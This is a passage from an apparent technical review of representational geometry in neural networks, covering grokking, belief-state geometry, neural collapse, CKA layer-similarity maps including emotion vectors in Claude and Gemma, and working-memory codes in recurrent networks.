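| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Grouped by $a+b$ | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
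| Grouped by $a-b$ | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Grouped at random | 0 of 20 | none |
| Ordinary, with weight norms copied from $a+b$ runs | 0 of 15 | none |

Grouping by $a-b$ is wrong for the task but did little harm, probably because it needs the same circle as the sum does. Its formula, $\cos\omega(a-b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b+\sin\omega a\sin\omega b$, differs from the one for the sum only in a sign. A network can satisfy random groups only by memorizing them.

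This is good evidence that a conflicting demand on the hidden states can block generalization, but weaker evidence that the shape itself matters, because random groups are also much harder to learn. At the strongest setting, networks given random groups took 10,000 epochs or more to fit even the training set. Grouping by $a\times b$ would be a cleaner control, since networks can learn modular multiplication but need the numbers in a different order around the circle.

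The evidence that the right geometry speeds up grokking is less convincing. Eight of the 30 runs with the correct groups failed, while every ordinary run succeeded. At the strongest setting, the typical run with the correct groups took 20 percent less time than an ordinary run from the same seed, but at the two weaker settings it took about 20 percent more.

Part of the problem was that the extra loss doubled or tripled the overall size of the weights. Large weights may well explain the failures, though the last row of the table shows that they don't explain the successes. When Howe kept the correct groups and limited weight growth by either of two methods, none of 40 runs stalled, compared with 6 of 20 without a limit. Holding the weight norm down without any groups, and so without any information about the circle, worked best, making grokking a median of 8.6 times faster than in ordinary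 training.

Kazanskii penalized dimensionality directly, using the total variance outside the $d$ largest principal directions as the penalty. Applied after a period of ordinary training, the penalty cut the average time to grok modular addition from 362,100 to 6,900 steps in MLPs, and from 66,400 to 33,000 steps in small transformers.

Much of the fiftyfold speedup in MLPs comes from a slow baseline, since ten times stronger weight decay alone cut the average to 27,200 steps. Sparing 16 of the 128 directions from the penalty was as fast as sparing 64, and sparing only two was slower, so the speedup doesn't come from forcing the activity into the few dimensions that a circle needs. In transformers two and four times as wide, all five runs grokked without the penalty. With it, only two of five grokked at twice the width and one of five at four times the width.

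In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) built a constraint into the architecture by scaling every residual-stream vector to length 1 and bounding the output scores. This removed the delay on modular addition, and accuracy on training and new pairs rose together. When the task was combining two permutations of five objects, where the order matters and known solutions don't use circles, the constrained network memorized the training set but never generalized. Yildirim concludes that a constraint has to suit the task. That may be true of Yildirim's constraint, but Kazanskii's penalty also sped up grokking on the permutation task. Fixed lengths stop the output scores from growing without limit, so they may work partly in the same way as Howe's limit on the weights.

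### Beliefs about a hidden source

For sequence prediction, the expected shape can come from the probabilities that an ideal observer would hold. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between a few states and emits a token with each move. The observer sees only the tokens. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the observer's probabilities for the states, known as the belief state, then after token $x$ it becomes

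$$\eta'=\frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. At first, an observer gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the next token is the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the fixed 0 comes next.

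With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the pattern of all possible beliefs can be calculated without training a network. Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in a transformer by fitting a linear map from the activity $h$ to the belief $b$, so that $b\approx Wh+c$. The map can stretch the activity by any amount, so a good fit is closer to a high CCA score than to a high Procrustes score. A good fit shows that the beliefs are linearly readable, but not that distances in activity space match distances between beliefs.

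For a process called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal, which the map recovered from the 64 dimensions of the last layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the model's loss fell. The fit also held for inputs left out of the fitting. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the center of the triangle.

The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about its state imply the same probabilities for the next token and differ only about later ones. No single layer contained the full belief geometry, but all layers combined did. Some improvement was likely because a joint fit uses more units. Still, distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) better than they matched distances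 between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token, while earlier layers may need them for later predictions.

These sources have at most five states and three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, August 2026) tested a source closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activity along one of eight unrelated feature directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone.

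A linear probe on the trained model recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe picked the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer, which was given the ring and the writing model's probabilities. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven directions, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41. Most of the score therefore comes from recognizing the current direction in the text, and only a small part from learning which direction tends to follow which.

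Jerpelea also tested whether the average activities for the eight directions lie on a ring. This is a separate question, because beliefs could be readable even if the averages didn't form a ring. Jerpelea averaged only over tokens before the first switch, to exclude traces of a previous, neighboring direction. A circle in the true order explained 38 percent of the variance among the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle. The ring is probably real but faint, since a circle in an arbitrary order explains 29 percent of the variance on average.

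### Meaning first, labels later

Many classifiers approach a geometry called neural collapse if training continues long after they fit the data. All examples with the same label move to a single point, and the points for the $K$ labels end up equally far apart, so the geometry no longer reflects any similarity between inputs with different labels. After subtracting the mean of these points, the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$.

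Modular addition is an exception. With 97 possible answers, neural collapse would need 96 dimensions, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes networks that use a two-dimensional circle. It shows that full separation lowers the prediction loss by at most a fixed amount, while the circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows with the number of answers. With enough weight decay, the circle therefore has the lower total loss. The paper also explains why the readout takes its final shape before the embeddings do. The gradient that reaches a hidden state is a combination of the readout's weight vectors, so once those vectors lie in a plane, the prediction loss can move the hidden states only within that plane, and weight decay shrinks their components outside it.

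*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines what happens before neural collapse in next-token models. In its simplest artificial language, each of the 800 inputs consists of a unique ID, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The next token is one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. The loss treats these labels as equally unrelated, even though RED_CIRCLE shares a color with RED_SQUARE and nothing with BLUE_STAR.

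At each checkpoint, they correlated the last layer's similarity matrix with two ideal matrices. The meaning matrix counts the attributes that two inputs share (0, 1 or 2), and the label matrix records only whether their labels are the same. The correlation with the meaning matrix rose early, nearly to 1 in some models, and was clearly visible at epoch 30. By epoch 10,000 it had declined, while the correlation with the label matrix had kept rising. Larger models moved further toward the meaning matrix and then further away from it, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the early arrangement.

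Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the arrangement by meaning, because neither contains it. Comparing every checkpoint with the last could also mislead, because linear CKA between the two ideal geometries is 5/7, or about 0.71. The curve could be near 0.71 at epoch 30 and then rise to 1, as it would if the network had been approaching its final geometry throughout.

The overlap between the two matrices also affects the evidence for the early arrangement, because a fully collapsed network would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the meaning matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, and the correlation with the meaning matrix again rose early and then fell.

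The early arrangement arises because inputs share tokens. An update for a dark red circle changes the weights for "dark red", which also moves every dark red square. In a simplified model without attention, Zhao and colleagues prove that the first update changes the representations approximately in proportion to

$$W(I+mB^\top B)$$

where $W$ holds the label directions, $m$ is the number of examples per label, and $B^\top B$ counts the attributes that each pair of labels shares. With 100 examples per label, the shared attributes dominate. If training then reaches the lowest possible loss, the representations must have the label geometry.

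The same sequence appeared in two more complex languages, one with sentence templates and one with nested phrases. In the nested language, the late shift was weaker, and narrow models kept much of the arrangement by meaning to the end. Across layers, the label geometry was generally strongest near the readout, and in the color and shape task the arrangement by meaning could persist in earlier layers.

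All these models trained on the same data for up to 10,000 epochs. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never get far enough in training to lose the first arrangement.

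## Comparing the layers of one network

A layer similarity map shows how similar each pair of layers in one network is, with the weights fixed. To make one, researchers run the same inputs through the network, record the activity at each layer and compute a similarity score for each pair. A network with 46 layers gives a 46-by-46 grid, usually drawn as a heatmap in which brighter means more similar. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself.

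A bright band that fades on both sides of the diagonal means the representation changes steadily with depth. A bright square marks a run of layers with nearly the same geometry, and a dark row and column mark one layer that differs from all the others. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) call the band a ridge and the square a plateau. They found a ridge in a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and a plateau in the upper layers of the same design trained on the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset.

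### Emotion vectors in Claude and Gemma

In 2026, Sofroniew and coworkers at Anthropic made such a map for 171 emotion concepts in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers. The base version has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The procedure has five steps.

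1. Have Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "serene".
2. Run the stories through the model. At each layer, average the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, then over all stories for the same emotion. Subtract the average over all emotions, which leaves one vector per emotion.
3. Remove the main directions of activity on emotionally neutral dialogues from these vectors.
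4. Compute the cosine between every two emotion vectors in a layer. This gives a table with 14,535 different pairs.
5. Compare the tables of two layers, again by their cosine.

Each row of the representation is an average over 1,200 texts, so the map describes only how the 171 averages are arranged.

The Claude map covers fourteen evenly spaced layers. Hollowell, judging from the published figure, describes a smooth transition from the earliest layers into a single plateau across the middle and late ones. Gemma's map has two distinct regimes. To find the boundary between them, Hollowell compared all 46 of Gemma's layers with layer 31, which is about two-thirds of the way up, the relative depth the Anthropic team had analyzed.

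| Gemma layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Nearest neighbors shared with layer 31, out of 10 | Correlation of second component with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.882 | – | 0.179 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.93 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.09 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.82 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.76 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.55 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.47 | 0.646 |

The first row, the embedding table, is the baseline for the others. The table looks up a fixed vector for each token, so its score of 0.882 comes from the words in the stories, before any layer has run. The first 22 layers score just below 0.9, close to this baseline, so only the later rise to 0.999 is evidence that the layers contributed to the emotion geometry.

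A score of 0.88 also leaves room for large differences. People rate emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated). In layer 31, the first principal component of the emotion vectors has a correlation of 0.72 with valence, and the second has a correlation of 0.67 with arousal. At the embedding table, the valence correlation is already 0.48, but the arousal correlation is only 0.18. The jump in the arousal correlation at layer 27 is smaller than it looks in the results table, because in layer 26 arousal was mostly on the third component, and the second and third together already had a correlation of 0.71 with it.

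A month later, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the procedure to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At two-thirds depth, the cosine tables of different models agreed at 0.992 to 0.996, slightly below the roughly 0.998 between tables computed from different resamples of the stories in one model. Some of the agreement between models probably comes from the stories, which were the same for every model. In a test of matching emotions between two halves of the story topics, simple word counts did as well as the models' vectors.

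To measure stability across depth, Hollowell took fourteen layers of each model, correlated the cosine tables of the seven in the upper half with one another, and averaged the correlations. Five of the models scored 0.992 to 0.993, and the base 27B model scored 0.949. (The 0.949 in the table above is a different quantity.) According to the tests fixed beforehand, instruction tuning made the geometry more stable, and larger size made it less stable among base models.

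Both effects came from layer 45, the last one. Without it, the base 27B model scored 0.994, the effect of tuning vanished and the effect of size changed sign. Six of the 21 pairs in the average involve layer 45, so its mean correlation with the other six layers must have been about 0.84. An average over pairs of layers can hide the influence of a single layer, so Hollowell recommends repeating any such comparison with one layer left out at a time.

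The divergence is real, since it reappeared when Hollowell extracted the vectors twice more with different seeds. The correlation between neighboring layers was 0.997 from layer 42 to 43, 0.909 from 43 to 44, and 0.980 from 44 to 45. Layer 45 was also harder to measure. Its two new extractions agreed at only 0.895, so the geometry there depends more on which stories are used.

The cause of the divergence is unknown. The September paper attributed it to a sudden drop in the length of the residual stream between layers 42 and 43, but the geometry hardly changed at that step, and the tuned model has a similar drop with a much milder divergence. Leaving out the unit that changed most, or the top ten or hundred, made the agreement worse, so a few units with extreme values don't explain it either. Final layers often specialize in producing the output, but that would apply to the other five models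 too. Size may not be the relevant difference, since Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the two smaller ones by distillation, on the outputs of a larger model.

In both 27B models, the emotion geometry came close to its later form at layer 23, where the plateau begins. The emotion words also first became readable at that layer, meaning that when the typical emotion vector was passed through the model's readout, its own emotion word ranked in the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 1,000, the words became readable only at layer 29, so whether the two changes coincide depends on the threshold. In the smaller models, the words were readable from the first layer, well before the geometry settled.

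### Small updates to a running sum

Neighboring layers of a transformer look alike partly by construction. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one token after $\ell$ layers, the next layer only adds an update $u_\ell$ to it:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+u_\ell$$

Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every update has length 0.2, at right angles to the start and to all other updates. After $k$ updates the squared length is $1+0.04k$, and for $j\le k$

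$$\cos(h_j,h_k)=\sqrt{\frac{1+0.04j}{1+0.04k}}$$

The cosine with the starting vector is 0.98 after one update and 0.71 after 25. No layer in this example repeats or refines what an earlier one did, but a map of the similarity between layers would still have a bright ridge along its diagonal. The ridge widens with depth because the updates stay the same length while the sum they are added to gets longer. The cosine with the starting vector stays above 0.95 for only the first two updates, but layer 25 has a cosine above 0.95 with each of the four layers before it. High similarity among the upper layers therefore doesn't have to mean that those layers do less.

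Linear CKA can be much higher still. Suppose each update uses directions that the starting state and the other updates don't, varies across inputs independently of everything before it, and distributes its variance among its directions in the same proportions as the starting state. After 25 updates, half the variance is new, but each update has only 0.04 times the variance of the starting state. Because CKA uses squared variances, the CKA between the starting state and the state after 25 updates is $1/\sqrt{1+25\times0.04^2}$, or 0.98, when there are many inputs.

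The two measures can agree more closely in real models. In the vision transformers that Jiang and colleagues tested, the average cosine between each layer and the last layer followed CKA closely. Only the cosine is affected by rotation, so they infer that the representation rotates little from layer to layer, which they attribute to the running sum.

The argument from construction applies only to layers that are close together. In base Gemma 2 27B, the average length of the residual stream vector grew from about 940 after the first layer to 42,900 after the last. If everything added in between had been at right angles to the first state, the cosine between the first and last states would be 0.02.

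### Nearly linear steps between layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how well a linear map could predict each layer from the one below it. They worked with transformer language models including GPT-2, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. With $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ as the representations of the two layers, centered and scaled to norm 1, their score is

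$$1-\min_A\|\tilde XA-\tilde Y\|_F^2$$

They call this a generalized Procrustes similarity, but $A$ can be any matrix, so the score is the share of variance that a linear regression explains. The scores were around 0.99.

The running sum could produce this score even if the layers' updates were highly nonlinear. If an update is a tenth as long as the stream and no linear map can predict any of it, the regression can still copy the old state, and the score is $1-0.01/1.01$, or about 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the lower layer and tried to predict only the update, the score dropped considerably. They also found that the updates were short compared with the stream, which they say partly explains the high scores.

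Their better evidence comes from removing layers. Removing a few of the most linear layers did little damage, and replacing them with a trained linear map did even less. This shows that those layers were dispensable, at least on the tests they used, which they could not have established from a similarity score.

In models with public checkpoints, the linearity of the whole stream fell gradually during pretraining. Fine-tuning raised the linearity of the updates alone in all 28 combinations of model and task, each time by more than the error margin. The two trends don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different quantities.

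Neighboring layers can become more similar while the step between them becomes less linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues pretrained small models with an extra loss that pushed the cosine similarity between neighboring layers towards 1. Linearity fell in every layer, and the 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suspect that the model compensated with more nonlinear processing, but they haven't tested this.

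### Blocks made by a few inputs

CKA maps of large image classifiers often contain a bright square that spans many layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced it to a small group of images. In those layers, these images had far larger activations than the rest, all in similar directions, so one principal component held most of the variance. CKA between two such layers is then close to the squared cosine between the values of their first principal components.

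The images in a group shared a simple visual feature. In one residual network they had blue backgrounds, and in another, which differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, and plain white images did the same for the second. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10 percent of test images with the largest values on the main component, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one network leaving out 1 percent was enough.

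A few inputs with large activations can make linear CKA high even when two layers represent almost all inputs in unrelated ways. Suppose 990 of 1,000 inputs have activation patterns of length 1, spread over about 50 directions, and that these patterns are unrelated in the two layers. The other ten inputs have patterns of length 10 that share one further direction in each layer. Linear CKA is then 0.98, but it falls to 0.05, the level expected by chance, if the ten inputs are removed.

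The block reflects large activations that are really in the network, but it isn't evidence that the layers treat ordinary images alike. It can also make the network's geometry look more stable during training than it is. Nguyen and colleagues found that the block formed early in training, but that the images responsible for it kept changing. They also trained networks without a block by penalizing the dominant component, without reducing accuracy on new images.

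Language models also have blocks. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) shows CKA maps of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B in which the middle layers form a block that excludes the first two layers and the last. The paper treats the block as evidence of redundancy and merges layers on that basis.

Language models also have extreme activations in their middle layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models it covers, the first token of a text triggers them, whatever the token is. Periods and newlines can also trigger them. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), such outliers persist through the middle layers and fade in the final ones. They could well cause the blocks, but so far the match in depth is only circumstantial evidence. Recomputing the map without these tokens would be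 an easy test. The emotion maps are less likely to be affected, because they leave out the first 49 tokens and compare cosines, which don't depend on vector length.

Some recent papers use other measures as well as CKA. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a CKA block to find a band of layers with a common geometry, then checks the band's edges against four other measurements. The band began at about layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and at about layer 34 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which groups layers to compress a model, uses cosine similarity by default. Cosine similarity gave no usable grouping for four models, including Gemma 2 2B, so the paper used CKA for those. The grouping of layers can therefore depend on the measure.

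### Too few inputs for the number of units

The two random layers of 8,192 units in the first section had a CKA of 0.89 because there were so few inputs for so many units. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data with $N$ inputs and $P_1$ and $P_2$ units:

$$\frac{P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\left(P_1^2+(N+1)P_1\right)\left(P_2^2+(N+1)P_2\right)}}$$

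If both layers have $P$ units, this is just $P/(P+N+1)$, which approaches 1 as units are added.

In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) tried to turn one network into another piece by piece. They trained each new piece to match the old one's activity, using CKA to measure the match. When they converted GPT-2 Large into GPT-2 Small, the untrained new blocks already scored 0.98 against the trained old ones, so training could barely raise the score.

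They compared batches of 256 passages and appear to have joined the activity at all 128 tokens of a passage into one row. That makes about 98,000 columns for the small model and 164,000 for the large one. For matrices of random numbers that size, the formula gives 0.998. Some of the 0.98 may still have been real similarity, because an untrained block passes on much of its input through the running sum.

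The bias comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, whose entries are large and positive in any representation. With few inputs and many units, the diagonals can outweigh everything else. The debiased estimator sets them to zero. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two $n\times n$ similarity matrices after that step, and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. Then

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

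$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

The first term multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the other two replace the usual centering. The estimator needs at least four inputs, so the square from the first section is just large enough. Rotating the square still gives a score of 1. Swapping two neighboring corners gives $H(K,L)=-1/3$ and $H(K,K)=H(L,L)=2/3$, so the score is −0.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary CKA. Of the 24 ways to assign inputs to corners, eight score 1 and sixteen score −0.5, so the average is 0. Ordinary CKA averages 0.67 over the same assignments.

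Subramaniam and colleagues got the conversion to work with the debiased score. The new GPT-2 Small reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 25.0, versus 28.0 for one trained normally with the same amount of computation. In their other conversions, debiasing made no difference or made the result worse.

The correction matters even more for brain recordings, where inputs are scarce. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with magnetic recordings of brain activity and got the same ordinary CKA whether or not the recordings were matched to the right images. Debiased CKA was about zero in both cases. In simulations, Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction gives nearly the same values as debiasing, and it also works for measures with no debiased version.

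With many inputs, the bias is small but not zero. For 25,000 inputs and 2,048 independent units in each layer, the formula gives a bias of 0.08. At about that size, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased scores of at most 0.0005 for shuffled pairs.

Debiasing doesn't remove blocks. Nguyen and colleagues used the debiased estimator and still found them. In the made-up case with ten long inputs, the debiased score is still 0.98, because the ten inputs are similar to one another and those similarities are off-diagonal entries, which debiasing keeps. Debiasing would remove the effect of a single long input in a direction of its own. Directions with little variance still have very little effect on the debiased score.

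Debiased CKA also doesn't correct for having only a sample of the units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that in this case the numerator is still right on average, but the denominator isn't. The denominator compares each representation with itself, so any accident of sampling enters twice and makes $H(K,K)$ too large. The score therefore tends to be too low. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, but it also affects anyone who stores only some of a layer's units to save space.

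## Working memory in recurrent networks, compared across time steps

A recurrent network can remember something in a fixed pattern of activity (a stable code) or in a pattern that changes between time steps (a dynamic code). The comparison of LSTM hidden states across words couldn't distinguish the two, because every step brought in a new word. Many working-memory tasks make the distinction possible, because the input stays blank during a delay between a brief stimulus and the network's response.

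### Cross-temporal decoding

In cross-temporal decoding, researchers train a decoder to read the remembered item from the activity at one time, then test it unchanged at every other time, much as a fixed probe is tested across checkpoints. The accuracies form a matrix, with training times along one side and test times along the other. The diagonal, where the two times are the same, shows when the item can be decoded. The rest of the matrix shows how long the same decoder keeps working. A stable code gives a square of high accuracy, while a dynamic code gives only a diagonal stripe, as *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) explains for brain recordings during speech.

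In the rotating square from the first section, which turns by 90 degrees at every step, a decoder trained to tell A from B at step 0 fails at step 1. At step 2 it labels every A as B and every B as A, so its accuracy is zero, and at step 4 it is perfect again. Accuracy well below chance therefore means that the item is still readable along the same axis, with the sign reversed.

Accuracy off the diagonal can be low because the code changed or because the signal was weaker at one of the two times. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) therefore counts a code as dynamic only if the off-diagonal score is significantly lower than the diagonal scores at both times. It also compares separate sets of trials, because shared noise would otherwise inflate the diagonal.

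New input makes the matrix harder to interpret. Miconi (2017), in *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, trained 200-unit networks to judge whether two brief stimuli, separated by a delay, were different. Decoders trained and tested at the same time step (the diagonal of the matrix) could identify the first stimulus until the response period. But a decoder trained during the first stimulus scored around or below chance when tested during the second. Some of this drop is unavoidable. If both stimuli enter the network in the same way, a decoder trained on the first will read the second when it arrives, and the second carries no information about the first.

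### A changing code with a stable geometry

Spaak and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. In the experiment most relevant to geometry, a spot appeared at one of eight places on a circle, and after a delay of up to 8.1 seconds the monkey had to look at where the spot had been. For each pair of places, the researchers took the difference in every neuron's firing rate and checked whether the pattern of differences was the same at two different times.

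The code for location changed significantly during the cue and just after it, then leveled off about 0.8 seconds after the cue appeared. Activity patterns from the cue period therefore poorly predicted those in the delay. But the relations between locations largely survived, since the 28 distances between the eight locations, measured early in the cue and again in the delay, correlated at 0.91.

Part of that 0.91 comes from the locations being arranged in a circle. Eight locations can be represented as points on a flat circle, which needs two dimensions, or by eight units where each location activates two units and shares one with each neighbor, which needs six. The distances between locations in these two codes still correlate at 0.90. The result is therefore good evidence that the order of the locations persisted, but much weaker evidence that the exact geometry did.

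Spaak and colleagues traced the changing code to two behaviors of single neurons. Neurons peaked at different times, in an order that repeated from trial to trial. Some neurons also changed their preferred location, including 37 of 100 location-selective neurons in the eight-location experiment. When they simulated neurons with fixed preferences, the code changed less but still substantially, so timing alone accounts for much of the change.

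### Slots or ages in the N-back task

In an N-back task, the network receives a series of objects and must indicate whether each one matches the object N steps earlier, so it has to store new objects while holding and retrieving earlier ones. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) fed images of 3D objects through a pretrained image classifier into recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative). The networks compared objects by location, identity or category with those one to three steps earlier, in sequences of six objects.

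The study tested three hypotheses. Under the slot hypothesis, each object has its own subspace (a set of directions in activity space) and stays there. Under the age hypothesis, the subspace depends on how long ago the object appeared, so every memory moves to a new subspace at each time step. Under the stimulus-specific hypothesis, memories also move at each step, but each object has its own sequence of subspaces. A decoder trained on an object at the step when it appears can be used to distinguish these hypotheses.

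| Hypothesis | Works on the same object at later steps | Works on other objects when they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | yes | no |
| Age | no | yes |
| Age, separate for each object | no | no |

The decoders transferred poorly to later steps, but worked almost as well on newly arrived objects as on the one they were trained on. Only the age hypothesis fits both results. However, the two are nearly the same result, because a decoder that reads whichever object has just arrived will read the second object at step 2 and can't also read the first.

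Lei and colleagues then fitted rotations between the decoders for the same object at different times. For four locations there are four decoders, each separating one location from the rest, and their weight vectors form a shape. Rotated decoders were nearly as accurate as newly trained ones, which they take as a sign that the structure of the memory is preserved over time. This test is fairly easy to pass, because if the decoders treat the four locations alike, their vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and any two regular tetrahedra match after rotation and rescaling.

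In a more informative test, Lei and colleagues swapped the rotations. A rotation fitted to one object still worked for another object of the same age, which again supports the age hypothesis, but a rotation fitted to a different time step did not work. They conclude that the transformation is shared across stimuli but not stable over time.

The failed swap across time doesn't mean that the network's rule changes. For example, a hidden state could have separate compartments for the current object, the previous one and the one before that, with all the contents moving along by one compartment at each step. This rule is linear and never changes. But a rotation fitted to the move from the first compartment to the second contains no information about the move from the second to the third, so the swap would fail here too. A handful of decoder vectors among 256 or 512 units leaves most of the rotation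 undetermined.

In networks trained on several properties, the original decoders became more accurate again at the step when the network had to recall the object. Lei and colleagues suggest that the memory partly returns to its original format for the comparison. A decoder that reads the current object instead of the remembered one would also improve at that step if matches are more common than chance, because both objects have the same property on a match. But that should have raised accuracy in networks trained on a single property too, and Lei and colleagues report the rise only in networks trained on several. Testing only non-matching trials would distinguish between the two explanations.

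The decoders pick out activity that the network uses. When Lei and colleagues pushed the hidden state across a decoder's boundary, the network became less likely to answer "match". Most of the lost probability went to "no action" and hardly any to "non-match", so the push seems to have disrupted the comparison more than it changed the remembered value.

Storing each feature's age as well as its content uses some of a recurrent network's capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes networks with a two-dimensional hidden state that had to reproduce their inputs after a delay. To keep $d$ features for $\tau$ steps, such a network must represent $d(\tau+1)$ combinations of feature and age. The networks maintained five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with a delay of three or more. In the first three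 cases, this amounts to five or six combinations.

### Making room for new input

In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) trained 100-unit networks to remember the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. They explain that moving the first memory protects it, because both lines enter through the same input weights. If the first memory stayed in the units those weights drive most selectively, the second line would overwrite it.

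The trained weights fit this account. During the first delay, units tuned to the first line received excitation from inputs with similar preferred orientations and inhibition from the rest. After the second line, many units had changed their tuning, and this pattern was present in the input weights of units holding the second line but no longer in those of units holding the first.

Cueva and colleagues argue that dynamic codes are generally necessary when several inputs share the same connections. This is plausible for networks that simply add input to their state, but a gated network could in principle leave the first item in place and route the second elsewhere, as in a slot memory. The GRUs and LSTMs in the N-back study had gates, but their memories still moved. Neither study tested whether preventing this movement would cause the first item to be lost.

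The two orientations ended up at nearly right angles to each other. An idealized version of the final state, for orientations $\theta$ and $\phi$, is

$$(\cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \cos2\phi,\ \sin2\phi)$$

This surface is a Clifford torus. The angles are doubled because a line looks the same after half a turn. The distance between two values of $\theta$ doesn't depend on $\phi$, whereas on a doughnut's surface the size of one of the circles would depend on the other angle. The participation ratio of the activity was near 2 after the first line and near 4 after the second, as the formula predicts.

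### Slow manifolds

A memory can stay readable on a slow manifold as well as at a fixed point. A slow manifold is a surface in activity space along which the state moves so slowly that little of the memory is lost before the network has to respond.

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks on a task with two successive patterns. To classify the networks, they stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network keep running without input. In 703 networks, the state stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory. In 534, it drifted to the same fixed point whatever the stimulus, so the memory had been on a slow manifold leading to that point. Another 182 networks ended in a repeating cycle, and in the remaining 105, which of these behaviors occurred depended on the stimulus.

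In the networks with slow manifolds, the activity of single units rose and fell during the delay, while a fixed linear projection of the activity kept the memory. The training method had explicitly encouraged such a projection, so its existence isn't surprising. Networks that stored memories at fixed points could keep them for any length of time, whereas those with slow manifolds kept them for about twice the usual delay and then gradually lost them. But the networks with slow manifolds tolerated noise in the first stimulus with more than ten times the variance of the stimulus itself, while modest noise pushed the other networks towards the wrong fixed point.

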